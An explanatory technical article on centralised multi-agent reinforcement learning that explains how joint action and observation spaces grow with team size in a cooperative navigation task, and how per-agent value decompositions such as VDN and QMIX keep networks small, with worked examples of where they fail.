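# Joint action and observation spaces in centralised multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how per-agent output heads keep networks small

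## One learner controlling several agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided only by a numerical reward. In the multi-agent version, several agents, such as robots or the units in a strategy game, act in the same environment at the same time. One way to train them, called centralised multi-agent reinforcement learning, is to treat them as a single learner. A program called a central controller receives everything the agents observe and, at each time step, picks a joint action, which consists of one action for each agent. A neural network can represent a joint action in more than one way, and the choice greatly affects how big the network must be.

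### Cooperative navigation and the basic terms

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) tests a new algorithm on several tasks, including cooperative navigation, in which n agents move on a flat plane that holds n landmarks. The agents have to cover all the landmarks without bumping into one another, and nobody assigns the landmarks in advance. At each time step every agent has the same m = 5 options: up, down, left, right, or do nothing. In *CESMA* (Lin, Debord and colleagues, 2019), a move is a push that accelerates the agent, and simulated physics determines the resulting motion. The maintained code for the task, the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, has three agents by default and runs each episode for 25 time steps. Agents and landmarks start at random points between −1 and 1 on the map, typically one or two units apart,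 according to *MPE*, the Foundation's general guide to these environments.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard loop, in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives an observation from the environment, and updates what it knows. The state is the full description of the environment at one moment. In *Simple Spread*, it consists of the position and velocity of every agent and the position of every landmark. An observation is what one agent receives, which may be less than the full state. With three agents, each observation in this task is a list of 18 numbers: the agent's own velocity and position (four numbers), the positions of the three landmarks relative to it (six), the positions of the other two agents relative to it (four), and four slots for messages, though the agents have no action for sending them. It leaves out the other agents' velocities.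 The joint observation combines all agents' observations at one time step.

The reward is a number that the environment returns after each step. Lin and colleagues define it as

r = −(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

where dⱼ is the distance from landmark j to whichever agent is nearest, with a further −1 on any step that has a collision. If the nearest agents are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 away from three landmarks, the reward is −1.2, or −2.2 if two agents have also collided. It makes no difference which agent covers which landmark. But two agents sitting on the same landmark leave another one uncovered, and the whole team pays for it.

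A push in the right direction may bring a reward only several steps later, so the learner maximises a sum that gives later rewards less weight: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Lowe and colleagues set γ to 0.95. Lin and colleagues lowered it to 0.9, which worked better for both their own method and the earlier one. In a 25-step episode, the final reward has a weight of about 0.29 when γ is 0.95 and 0.08 when γ is 0.9.

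A policy is the rule that turns what an agent knows into an action, or into a probability for each action. The Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on. Cooperative navigation is too large to solve by hand, but Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, has a one-agent example that is small enough. A corridor has three cells. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, after which nothing more happens, and γ = 0.9. For an agent in the middle cell, the value of stepping right satisfies

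Q = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × Q,

because a failed step puts the agent back in the same position one time step later. So Q = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.98. Stepping left and then heading back to the right is worth about 0.79. An agent that knows both numbers only has to take the action with the larger one.

### What the networks compute

In the corridor, a table with a few entries can hold every Q-value. Positions in cooperative navigation are continuous, so a table cannot list them all, and a neural network replaces it. The network receives a list of numbers and passes it through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and units in the hidden layers, which are all those before the last, then apply a simple nonlinear function to that sum. Each unit in the last layer, called the output layer, produces one number. Training adjusts the weights but does not add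 or remove units, so the designer fixes the size of the output layer beforehand by deciding what each output means.

In cooperative navigation, a network for a single agent takes the agent's 18-number observation as input and outputs five numbers, one for each action. In a deep Q-network (DQN), these numbers are Q-values, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. In a network that represents a policy directly, they are scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the agent samples its action according to these probabilities. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 become probabilities of roughly 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.03.

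Actor-critic methods use two networks. *Directed Information* (2026) describes the actor as mapping a state to an action, and the critic as mapping a state and an action to an estimate of future reward. The critic therefore outputs a single number. After action a moves the system from state s to state s′ with reward r, training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimate Q(s, a) and the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the next action. The target is a slightly better estimate because it includes the observed reward. Training also adjusts the actor's weights to make actions with high critic estimates more likely.

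*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) presents a simple variant in which the critic estimates only V(s), the value of state s, and the actor's training signal is r + γV(s′) − V(s). The signal is positive when a step turned out better than the critic estimated, and the actor's last action then becomes more likely. All these methods use the critic only during training, and the actor runs alone afterwards.

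### Shared reward with full and with partial observation

A central controller maximises a single number, so it fits most naturally where all agents share the same reward. Lin and colleagues treat cooperative navigation this way. *Simple Spread* differs slightly because only the agents that collide receive its collision penalty, and a setting determines how much this individual part of the reward weighs against the shared part. The two have equal weight by default, so agents can receive different rewards on the same step.

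If every agent observes the full state, the shared-reward problem is a multi-agent Markov decision process. Amato defines it by a set of n agents, a set of states with a starting distribution, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a reward function, and a time limit or discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given state and joint action. The reward function gives one number for each state and joint action. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and joint action, not on how the system reached that state.

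The partially observable version is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent and an observation function, which gives the probability of each joint observation given the joint action and the resulting state. A solution is a set of n policies, one for each agent, each of which may use only that agent's own history of actions and observations.

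An agent's past observations can reveal something that its current observation leaves out. In cooperative navigation, for example, an agent cannot observe how fast its neighbour is moving, but it can work this out from the change in the neighbour's relative position since the last step. Amato warns that policies without memory can be arbitrarily worse than policies with it, though they do well where the history adds little. Lowe and colleagues used policies without memory in all their experiments.

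A Dec-POMDP is much harder to solve than an ordinary Markov decision process. An algorithm can solve a Markov decision process optimally in time polynomial in the size of the problem, which includes the number of joint actions. Solving a Dec-POMDP over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The documentation of *Simple Spread* describes its default setting as fully observable, while Lin and colleagues call nearly the same observations partial because they omit the other agents' velocities. By the definition above, Lin and colleagues are right, but the partial observability is mild. *Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a harsher variant, in which an agent observes the others only while they are inside a fixed field of view. *Simple Spread* has a similar option that limits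 each agent to observing its nearest neighbours. According to the Farama Foundation, the task generally remains solvable under that limit, since agents can learn to cover whatever landmark is locally best.

### Who sees what

A Dec-POMDP requires decentralised action, but it does not specify how the agents' policies are produced, and agents in some teams do not have to act separately. Amato distinguishes the agents, which act, from the learning algorithm, which improves their policies. Only the algorithm needs the reward, so a trained policy can run where no reward is available.

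| Arrangement | What the learning algorithm uses during training | What each agent's action depends on after training |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller | All observations, all actions, the shared reward | All agents' observations |
| Centralised training with decentralised execution | All observations, all actions, the shared reward, sometimes the state | The agent's own observations |
| Independent learners | One agent's observations and actions, the shared reward | The agent's own observations |

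With a central controller, a single policy receives the joint observation, or the history of joint observations, and returns the joint action, which the agents carry out. The controller is still needed after training, so at every step every observation must reach it and every instruction must travel back. Amato summarises this requirement as "fast, free, and perfect communication". This is easy to provide in a simulation or a computer game, but much harder for drones with a poor radio link.

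In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents need one another's information only during training. In the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, each agent has an actor that receives only its own observation, and a critic that receives the observations and actions of all agents. Only the actors are used after training. Lin and colleagues first train a central controller, then train a separate network for each agent to imitate the controller's choices from that agent's observation alone. Amato says that nobody has formally defined centralised training with decentralised execution, and includes any method that uses something in training that will not be available during execution.

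Independent learners share only the reward. Each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This requires no simulator or communication, so it suits agents that must learn during deployment, without a central training phase.

### Why use a central controller

The most obvious advantage of a single controller is that it has more information than any one agent. In *Simple Spread*, no agent observes another's velocity, but each observes its own, so the joint observation contains the complete state. This makes the problem fully observable for the controller, although it is partially observable for every agent, and any single-agent method can then be applied.

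Suppose that agent 2 is halfway between two landmarks, drifting left in one case and right in another. A controller would send agent 1 to the right-hand landmark in the first case and the left-hand one in the second. Acting alone and without memory, agent 1 receives the same observation in both cases and has to respond the same way, so it will be wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues call this the partial observability problem of decentralization. They prove a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the length of the episode and the rate at which the separate policies fail to match the controller. In their experiments the loss was sometimes negligible, which fits this task, where each agent's observation leaves out little.

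The other advantage of a single learner is that it avoids the non-stationary environment each agent faces when the agents learn separately. For example, agent 1 may learn to head for the left-hand landmark because agent 2 usually goes right. If agent 2, which is also learning, starts to go left, the same action by agent 1 in the same state now ends in a collision, although the physics of the environment has not changed. Lowe and colleagues note that the probability of the next state given the current state and all n actions, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), stays the same whatever policies the agents follow. The probability given only agent 1's action, P(s′ | s, a₁), is an average over the other agents' likely actions, so it shifts whenever their policies shift. This also makes stored experience misleading, since a record of what happened after agent 1 went left describes partners who no longer behave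 that way.

Garrido-Merchán states that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process if the other agents' policies are frozen, but not if those agents are also learning. A central controller chooses all n actions, so there are no other learners whose policies could change during training.

How much this matters in practice depends on the learning method. Amato reports that independent Q-learning may never converge, and that the conditions under which it does remain an open question. Methods that adjust a policy directly converge to a local optimum if all agents update at the same time and on the same data, because their separate steps together equal a step on the joint objective. Amato adds that critics with access to every agent's information often do no better than independent ones, and sometimes do worse. This weakens the case for centralising the critic, but it is a weaker argument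 against a central controller, which still has the extra information when the agents act.

The experiments on cooperative navigation suggest that centralisation helps, but they don't settle the matter. With two agents, the team that Lowe and colleagues trained with centralised critics had almost half as many collisions as a team of independent actor-critic learners, but got only slightly closer to the landmarks. Lin and colleagues needed about 50,000 episodes to train a central controller to an average reward of −350, and another 7,000 or so to transfer its behaviour to separate agents with a reward above −355. Lowe and colleagues' algorithm took 80,000 episodes, and sometimes more than 100,000, to pass the same threshold. Lin and colleagues kept the controller's network no larger than those it was compared with, so extra capacity does not explain the difference, but they averaged over only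 three runs.

Despite these gains, centralised control has two drawbacks. The controller must communicate with the agents if it keeps controlling them after training, and the joint action and observation spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents.

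## How joint action and observation spaces grow with the number of agents

### Counting joint actions

In cooperative navigation with two agents, each of agent 1's five actions can be paired with any of agent 2's five, giving 25 joint actions. A third agent with five actions raises the number to 125. In general, n agents have |A₁| × |A₂| × … × |Aₙ| joint actions, where |Aᵢ| is the number of actions available to agent i. For example, a team whose members have 5, 5 and 2 actions has 50 joint actions. If every agent has m actions, there are mⁿ joint actions.

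The sum of the action counts, mn, is much smaller. It is the length of a list that gives each agent's options separately.

| Agents (n) | Joint actions (5ⁿ) | Sum of the action counts (5n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 15 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 30 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| 20 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 100 |

If each agent has five actions, adding an agent multiplies the number of joint actions by five but adds only five to the total number of individual actions. A program that checked a million joint actions per second would need about three years to check every joint action of 20 agents for a single time step.

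The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, but only polynomially with the number of actions per agent. With three agents, doubling the actions available to each from 5 to 10 multiplies the number of joint actions by eight, from 125 to 1,000. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the correct count of 10ⁿ for n agents with ten actions each, but also describes the number of state-action pairs in single-agent learning as exponential in the number of states and actions. That number is the product of the two counts, so doubling the number of states doubles the number of pairs.

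Amato points out that a controller choosing by enumeration has to consider the product of the agents' action counts, while one that chooses the agents' actions one at a time considers only their sum. Each later choice must then take the earlier ones into account. In *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025), a supervisor builds the joint action in this way. With three agents and five actions each, the supervisor may have assigned no actions yet, one action (5 possibilities) or two (25 possibilities), so each state of the environment becomes 31 states for the supervisor. With n agents and m actions each, it becomes (mⁿ − 1)/(m − 1) states, which means the exponential growth has moved from the set of actions to the set of states.

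In some problems, many joint actions have the same effect. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, give the example of 12 interchangeable agents with two actions, a and b. Eight of them can choose a and four choose b in 495 ways, all with the same effect, so recording how many agents choose each action is enough. This reduces the 4,096 joint actions to 13 combinations of counts. With five actions, 20 interchangeable agents would have 10,626 combinations of counts instead of 9.5 × 10¹³ joint actions.

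This only works if swapping two agents' actions never changes the reward or the probabilities of the next states. Cooperative navigation does not meet that condition. If agent 1 is to the left of agent 2, they move apart when agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right, but swapping those actions moves them towards each other. With three agents, the controller therefore has 125 different joint actions to choose from.

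### The size of a set and the length of its encoding

The number of joint observations grows in the same way. If each agent can receive 10 different observations, n agents have 10ⁿ joint observations, or a million for six agents. But a neural network's input only has to be long enough to represent each joint observation differently, so the network does not need a separate input for each one.

A common way to encode one of 10 options is a one-hot code, a list of 10 numbers with a 1 in the position of the chosen option and 0 everywhere else. Joining six agents' one-hot codes end to end gives a list of 60 numbers, and each of the million joint observations produces a different list. For n agents, the joined code has 10n numbers.

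For six agents with ten possible observations each, a one-hot code for the joint observation would need a million inputs, all but one of which would be 0 at any time. A table of Q-values grows even faster, because it needs one entry for every pair of joint observation and joint action. If each agent has five actions, a table for n agents needs 10ⁿ × 5ⁿ = 50ⁿ entries, which is 125,000 for three agents and more than 15 billion for six.

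When observations are continuous, the number of possible observations is even less related to the length of the input. In *Simple Spread* with three agents, each agent can receive infinitely many different observations, but each observation consists of only 18 numbers.

The short code limits what the first layer can represent. With a one-hot code for the whole joint observation, each joint observation has its own weights in the first layer, so the network can store a separate answer for each. With joined codes, all joint observations in which agent 1 observes the same thing share some weights. This helps the network generalise to combinations that were not in its training data, but a single layer can only add up one contribution from each agent. The hidden layers have to learn anything that depends on a combination, such as that agent 1 should go left only when agent 2 is on the right. The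 short code also doesn't reduce the number of situations the controller may face, which affects how much experience it needs.

A joint action can also be encoded compactly, as a one-hot vector for each agent. With three agents and five actions each, a critic that takes the joint action as input needs only 15 inputs for it. With ten agents, 50 inputs can represent any of the 9,765,625 joint actions. A standard DQN outputs a separate value for each joint action, so its output layer would need 9,765,625 units.

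### A DQN can use the same input as an actor-critic method

Lin and colleagues trained their central controller with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic algorithm. They write that they chose it to avoid "exploding input nodes" and exploding output nodes, and that with DDPG the number of each grows only linearly with the number of agents. This explanation is right for the outputs but wrong for the inputs.

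Their input is short because they join the agents' observations into one list. They describe this step before they choose an algorithm, and name both DDPG and DQN as algorithms that could use the result. A DQN that received the same list would have exactly as many input units as their actor. An actor would have an exponentially large input layer if it instead received a one-hot code of the whole joint observation.

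*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares methods including a variant of DQN and an actor-critic method. Both the DQN variant and the actor take the joint history of actions and observations as input. The DQN variant returns a value for every joint action, whereas the actor returns a separate probability distribution for each agent.

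### Why the joined input can grow quadratically

The length of the joined observations grows linearly with the number of agents only if the length of each agent's observation stays fixed. Lowe and colleagues likewise say that their critic's input grows linearly with the number of agents "depending on what information is contained in" the part that describes the state.

In cooperative navigation, an agent observes all the other agents and landmarks, so its observation gets longer with each added agent. In Lin and colleagues' version, the observation contains the agent's own velocity (2 numbers), the relative positions of n landmarks (2n) and the relative positions of the other agents (2(n − 1)), which makes 4n numbers in total. The central controller receives n such observations, or 4n² numbers, so doubling the number of agents from three to six quadruples its input from 36 numbers to 144.

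The Farama Foundation's code for *Simple Spread* adds the agent's own position and two message slots for each of the other agents, so with n agents an observation has 6n numbers and the joined input has 6n². *QLLM* (2025), which uses the same task with larger teams, reports observation sizes that fit this formula, with 36 numbers for 6 agents, 90 for 15 and 150 for 25. The joined inputs therefore have 216, 1,350 and 3,750 numbers.

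| Agents (n) | Joined observations, Lin and colleagues (4n²) | Joined observations, *Simple Spread* (6n²) | Full state (6n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 54 | 18 |
| 6 | 144 | 216 | 36 |
| 10 | 400 | 600 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 120 |

Most of the joined input is repetition. The full state takes 4n + 2n = 6n numbers, four for each agent and two for each landmark. The joined observations describe each landmark n times, once from every agent's point of view. In *Simple Spread* they also include 2n(n − 1) message slots that are always zero. A designer with access to the state can therefore use it directly as the input, which then grows linearly with n.

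Quadratic growth is far slower than exponential growth, and a modern network can handle an input layer with 2,400 units. But repetition may make learning harder. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tried several inputs for a critic in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles where each agent controls one unit and teams have up to 27 agents. Joined observations worked poorly, especially in battles with many agents. This result does not isolate the effect of length, because joined observations also leave out anything that no agent can see.

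In a cleaner comparison, they gave the critic the game's own description of the state together with one agent's observation, either with or without the overlapping features. Removing the overlap raised the median win rate from 85.9% to 93.8% in a battle with 27 agents, and from 63.3% to 84.4% in another difficult battle, though results in the second varied a lot between runs. In the other 21 battles, the two versions were within about three percentage points of each other, so the extra length usually did little harm.

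Another way to shorten the input is to leave out distant agents. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026) gives each agent's critic only the observations and actions of the K nearest agents, and describes this input as constant in size. That is true if each observation has a fixed length. In cooperative navigation, each observation contains 4n numbers, so K observations contain 4Kn, and the input still grows linearly with n unless observations are also limited to nearby agents and landmarks.

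### Joint histories under partial observation

When the joint observation does not reveal the full state, the controller may need to remember earlier joint observations, so the number of possible inputs also grows with time. If each of n agents can receive o different observations at each step, there are oⁿ possible joint observations per step and oⁿᵗ possible joint histories after t steps. With three agents, 10 possible observations per agent and a 25-step episode, there are 10⁷⁵ possible joint histories.

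Including an agent's own actions makes the number of possible histories even larger. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the number for a single agent at step t as (mo)ᵗ. With five actions and 10 observations, that is 2,500 after two steps. Amato notes that observations alone are sufficient for deterministic policies, because an agent that always responds in the same way can work out its past actions from what it observed. They may not be sufficient when the policy is random.

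A deterministic policy specifies an action for every possible history, so the number of policies grows faster than the number of histories. Karabulut and Braun use a small example with two actions, two observations and two decisions. An agent needs one action for the start and one for each observation it might then receive, so it has 2³ = 8 possible policies. With three decisions it has 2⁷ = 128, and with four it has 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The exponent grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so researchers call this growth doubly exponential.

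A central controller has even more possible policies. In the two-decision example, two agents acting separately have 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of policies. A controller for the same two agents picks one of four joint actions at the start and one after each of the four possible joint observations, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 policies. In the additional policies, an agent's action depends on what the other agent observed.

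As with single observations, the number of possible histories does not determine the length of the input. Joining one-hot codes for three agents over 25 steps takes 10 × 3 × 25 = 750 numbers, although there are 10⁷⁵ possible joint histories. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the features of a critic that uses joint histories grow linearly with the number of agents at best and exponentially at worst. The joined codes grow linearly if each agent's observation has a fixed length, whereas giving every joint history its own feature would make the number of features grow exponentially.

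A recurrent network avoids even the 750 inputs. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it at each step by combining it with the new joint observation. In the example, the network would receive 30 new numbers per step, however long the episode lasted.

The hidden state summarises the history, but it may not keep everything important. If two histories lead to nearly the same hidden state, the controller will respond to them in nearly the same way, which is a problem only when they require different joint actions. Amato adds that many implementations train on short sequences, such as 10 steps, although strictly they should use whole histories. A network trained on 10-step sequences gets little direct training in retaining information for longer than that.

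In *Simple Spread*, a central controller needs to remember earlier observations only when each agent sees just its surroundings. For example, one agent might pass a landmark early in the episode and move on. The controller could later send another agent there only if the hidden state still contained the landmark's position.

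## Why a DQN enumerates joint actions, and value networks that avoid it

A standard DQN has a separate output for each joint action because both training and acting require the highest Q-value among all available actions.

### The maximum in the DQN loss

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the DQN and trained it to play Atari video games from screen images. For a step from state s to s′ with reward r, training reduces the loss

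(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))².

θ denotes the network's current weights, and θ⁻ denotes an earlier copy that stays fixed during the update. The maximum runs over every action a′ available in s′.

Suppose the reward is −1.2, γ is 0.9, and the network's five outputs for the next state are −6, −5, −8, −7 and −9. The target is −1.2 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.7. If the network gives the chosen action a value of −6.2, the update moves that value up towards −5.7. The outputs for the other four actions in state s do not appear in the loss, so they change only through the hidden layers that all outputs share.

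The actor-critic target described earlier uses the value of one particular next action, whereas the DQN target uses the value of the best one. A DQN can therefore learn about good behaviour from data that a worse policy produced. Mnih and colleagues relied on this because their network acted at random part of the time and trained on random samples from a memory of the last million frames. Each update computed a maximum for each of 32 stored transitions, and choosing the best action during play required one more.

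Some earlier networks took the action as an additional input and returned a single Q-value, so finding the maximum required a separate run for every action. Mnih and colleagues instead gave the network one output per action, which produces all the Q-values in a single run. Their games had between 4 and 18 valid actions, which kept the output layer small. This design is still standard. For example, in the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network for a game with six actions has six outputs, and the largest output determines the action.

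### From one output per action to mⁿ outputs

The argument that a central DQN needs an exponentially large output layer is short:

1. A DQN has a separate output for each action.
2. The action of a central controller is a joint action.
3. With n agents and m actions each, there are mⁿ joint actions.
4. A DQN that acts as a central controller therefore has mⁿ outputs.

Each output unit has one weight for every unit in the last hidden layer. With 200 units in that hidden layer and five actions per agent, the output layer needs only 200 × 125 = 25,000 weights for three agents, but 200 × 9,765,625, or about 1.95 billion, for ten agents and about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. If it had five units for each agent instead, it would need 3,000 weights for three agents, 10,000 for ten and 20,000 for twenty.

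A layer with 1.95 billion weights takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, so it would fit on a modern graphics processor. Training it is harder, because each transition trains the output of only one joint action. Mnih and colleagues trained on 10 million frames. If a controller for ten agents chose joint actions at random for 10 million steps, it would try each one about once on average, counting all states together. Each joint action also has its own output weights, so the layer has no built-in way to share what it learns between two joint actions that differ only in agent 10's action.

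Lin and colleagues make the same argument more cautiously, writing that the number of outputs will "typically" grow exponentially. Their caution is justified because, although the number of joint actions a central controller can choose from is simple arithmetic, giving each one its own output is a design decision.

### Using the joint action as an input

A Q-network can instead take the joint action as an input, as a critic does. With ten agents, the one-hot codes for the joint action add 50 numbers to the input, and the single output needs only 200 weights. With enough hidden units, the network can still represent any table of Q-values.

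Finding the maximum now takes most of the computation, which still grows as mⁿ even though the network is small. Each run of the network gives the value of one joint action, so a team of ten needs 9,765,625 runs to find the best joint action in one state. Computing the targets for a batch of 32 transitions takes 312.5 million runs. If the only information about the function is the values already computed, a search must check every joint action to guarantee the exact maximum, because any one it skips might have the highest value.

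An approximate search takes much less computation than enumerating every joint action. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, mention an earlier method that uses coordinate ascent, which improves one agent's action at a time while the others stay fixed. For ten agents with five actions each, one pass through the team takes about 50 evaluations.

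But the search stops at any joint action that no agent can improve by changing only its own action. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both choose their first action, 0.5 if both choose their second, and 0 otherwise. If the search starts with both on their second action, changing either one lowers the value to 0, so the search stops there and misses the joint action worth 1. Actor-critic methods also replace the exact maximum with something that takes less computation, an actor network that learns to output good actions.

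### One value per agent

The exact maximum becomes cheap if the Q-function has a suitable structure. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use the simplest one, a sum with one term per agent:

Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ).

Agent i's action affects only the i-th term, so maximising each term separately maximises the sum. For example, if agent 1's two actions have values 3 and 1, and agent 2's have values 0 and 2, the four joint actions are worth 3, 5, 1 and 3. The largest individual values, 3 and 2, add up to the maximum of 5. With ten agents and five actions each, the network has 50 outputs, and finding the best joint action means picking the largest of five numbers for each agent.

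A value decomposition network (VDN) trains with the ordinary DQN loss, using the sum of the agents' values as the Q-value. It needs only the team's reward, since the gradient passes back through the sum to every agent's term. Each transition trains one output per agent, so if the agents act at random, each of the 50 outputs is updated on about a fifth of all steps.

The separate terms are not themselves Q-functions, because adding 1 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 1 from all of agent 2's would leave the sum unchanged.

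In Sunehag and colleagues' version, each agent's term depends only on that agent's own history, so that the agents can later act separately. A central controller doesn't need this restriction and can compute every term from the joint observation. The only limitation is then that the joint value must be a sum of these terms.

Lin and colleagues also mention action branching, which applies a similar idea to a single agent with several controls, such as the motors of a robot. In the form that Flavin and Sen (2026) describe in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, shared hidden layers lead to one output for the value of the state and a separate group of outputs, or branch, for each control:

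Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = V(s) + A₁(s, a₁) + … + Aₙ(s, aₙ).

Each Aᵢ, called an advantage, is the contribution of one choice relative to the value of the state. With one branch per agent, a team of ten needs 51 outputs, including one for V(s). This extra output does not let the network represent anything new, since a plain sum could add V(s)/n to each agent's values, but it may make learning easier because every transition trains V(s), whatever the agents did. Flavin and Sen note that if all agents observe the full state, the team is formally a single agent with several controls, so methods for teams also apply to complicated single agents.

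Both designs satisfy what researchers call the individual-global-max condition. It requires that the best joint action consist of each agent's own best action:

argmax Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(s, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(s, aₙ)),

where argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. In a decentralised team, the condition lets each agent choose alone without contradicting the team's Q-function. For a single controller, Flavin and Sen say, its main purpose is to make the maximum computable.

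A sum is accurate when the agents' contributions are separate. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a reward with one part that depends on agent 1's observation and action, and another that depends on agent 2's. In cooperative navigation, however, the value of agent 1 moving towards a landmark depends on whether agent 2 is moving towards the same one, and a sum can't represent that dependence.

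### Monotonic mixing

*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a more flexible function, and Rashid and colleagues' 2020 paper is a longer account of the same method. A second network, the mixing network, combines the agents' values into one Q-value. It must be monotonic, which means that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Monotonicity guarantees the individual-global-max condition, which means that the team's Q-value is highest when each agent takes the action with its highest individual value. If agent 1 switches to that action from any starting joint action, the team's Q-value cannot fall. The same is true as each of the other agents switches, so the final joint action is at least as good as the starting one. Since the starting one was arbitrary, no joint action can be better. As Amato notes, the computation needed to find the maximum is then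 linear in the number of agents.

The mixing network is monotonic because none of its weights are negative, so raising an agent's value never lowers the output. Another network computes those weights from the state, which lets the state affect the output in any way.

Rashid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. They earn 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if both choose A. The additive table with the smallest squared error gives these outcomes values of 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5. A monotonic mixer can represent the game exactly. For example, if each agent's value is 0 for A and 1 for B, the mixer can map totals of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 8.

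The additive fit still identifies the right joint action here, but its maximum is too low, and that maximum is used in the target for the previous step. Rashid and colleagues show the effect by adding an earlier step in which agent 1 chooses between this game and one that always gives a reward of 7. After 5,000 episodes of random play, VDN's estimate for the best outcome of this game was 6.51, so agent 1 chose the guaranteed 7. With QMIX, which learned the correct value of 8, agent 1 chose this game.

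QMIX cannot represent a game exactly if an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same time step. For instance, if the payoff when both agents choose A is 2 instead of 0, each agent's best action is to match the other's. The closest monotonic fit correctly assigns 8 to the best joint action, but it wrongly assigns 4/3 to each of the other three. It still identifies the best joint action and its value, which is all that acting and computing the target require.

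### A test with two equally good answers

The matching game is harder. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not:

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 0 | 1 |

In any additive table, the two diagonal entries add up to the same total as the other two. Here the diagonal adds up to 2 and the other entries to 0. If all four joint actions occur equally often in the data, the best additive fit is 0.5 everywhere. Neither agent then has a reason to prefer one action over the other, so if both break ties at random, their actions mismatch half the time.

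A monotonic mixer also fails. Suppose agent 1's first action has at least as high an individual value as its second. The mixer must then rank the first action at least as high for the team, whatever agent 2 does. But when agent 2 chooses its second action, agent 1's first action earns 0 and its second earns 1. The opposite order fails when agent 2 chooses its first action.

The closest monotonic fits have a mean squared error of 1/6, compared with 1/4 for the additive fit. There are four of them, depending on which action each agent prefers. Two are shown here, with the joint action written as agent 1's choice followed by agent 2's:

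| Joint action | Payoff | Additive fit | Monotonic fit, both agents prefer 1 | Monotonic fit, agent 1 prefers 1 and agent 2 prefers 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agents match and earn 1 if both prefer action 1, but they choose (1, 2) and earn nothing if the first prefers action 1 and the second prefers action 2. Both fits have the same error, so the training loss does not favour either one.

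In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) study the same game with one agent's actions swapped, so that the agents earn 1 when their choices differ. They prove that no method obeying the individual-global-max condition can represent this game. If either agent strictly preferred one action, every best joint action would have to include it, but that agent's action differs between the two best joint actions. If neither agent had a preference, all four joint actions would have to be equally good, but only two are. In their experiment, VDN, QMIX and a more flexible method called QPLEX all kept a non-zero error. QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies the condition, so its error comes from the condition itself.

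*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also formulates the complete class of functions that satisfy the condition, and adds a small "fixing" layer to earlier methods so that they can represent more of that class. The matching game lies outside the class, so no method with such a layer can represent it exactly.

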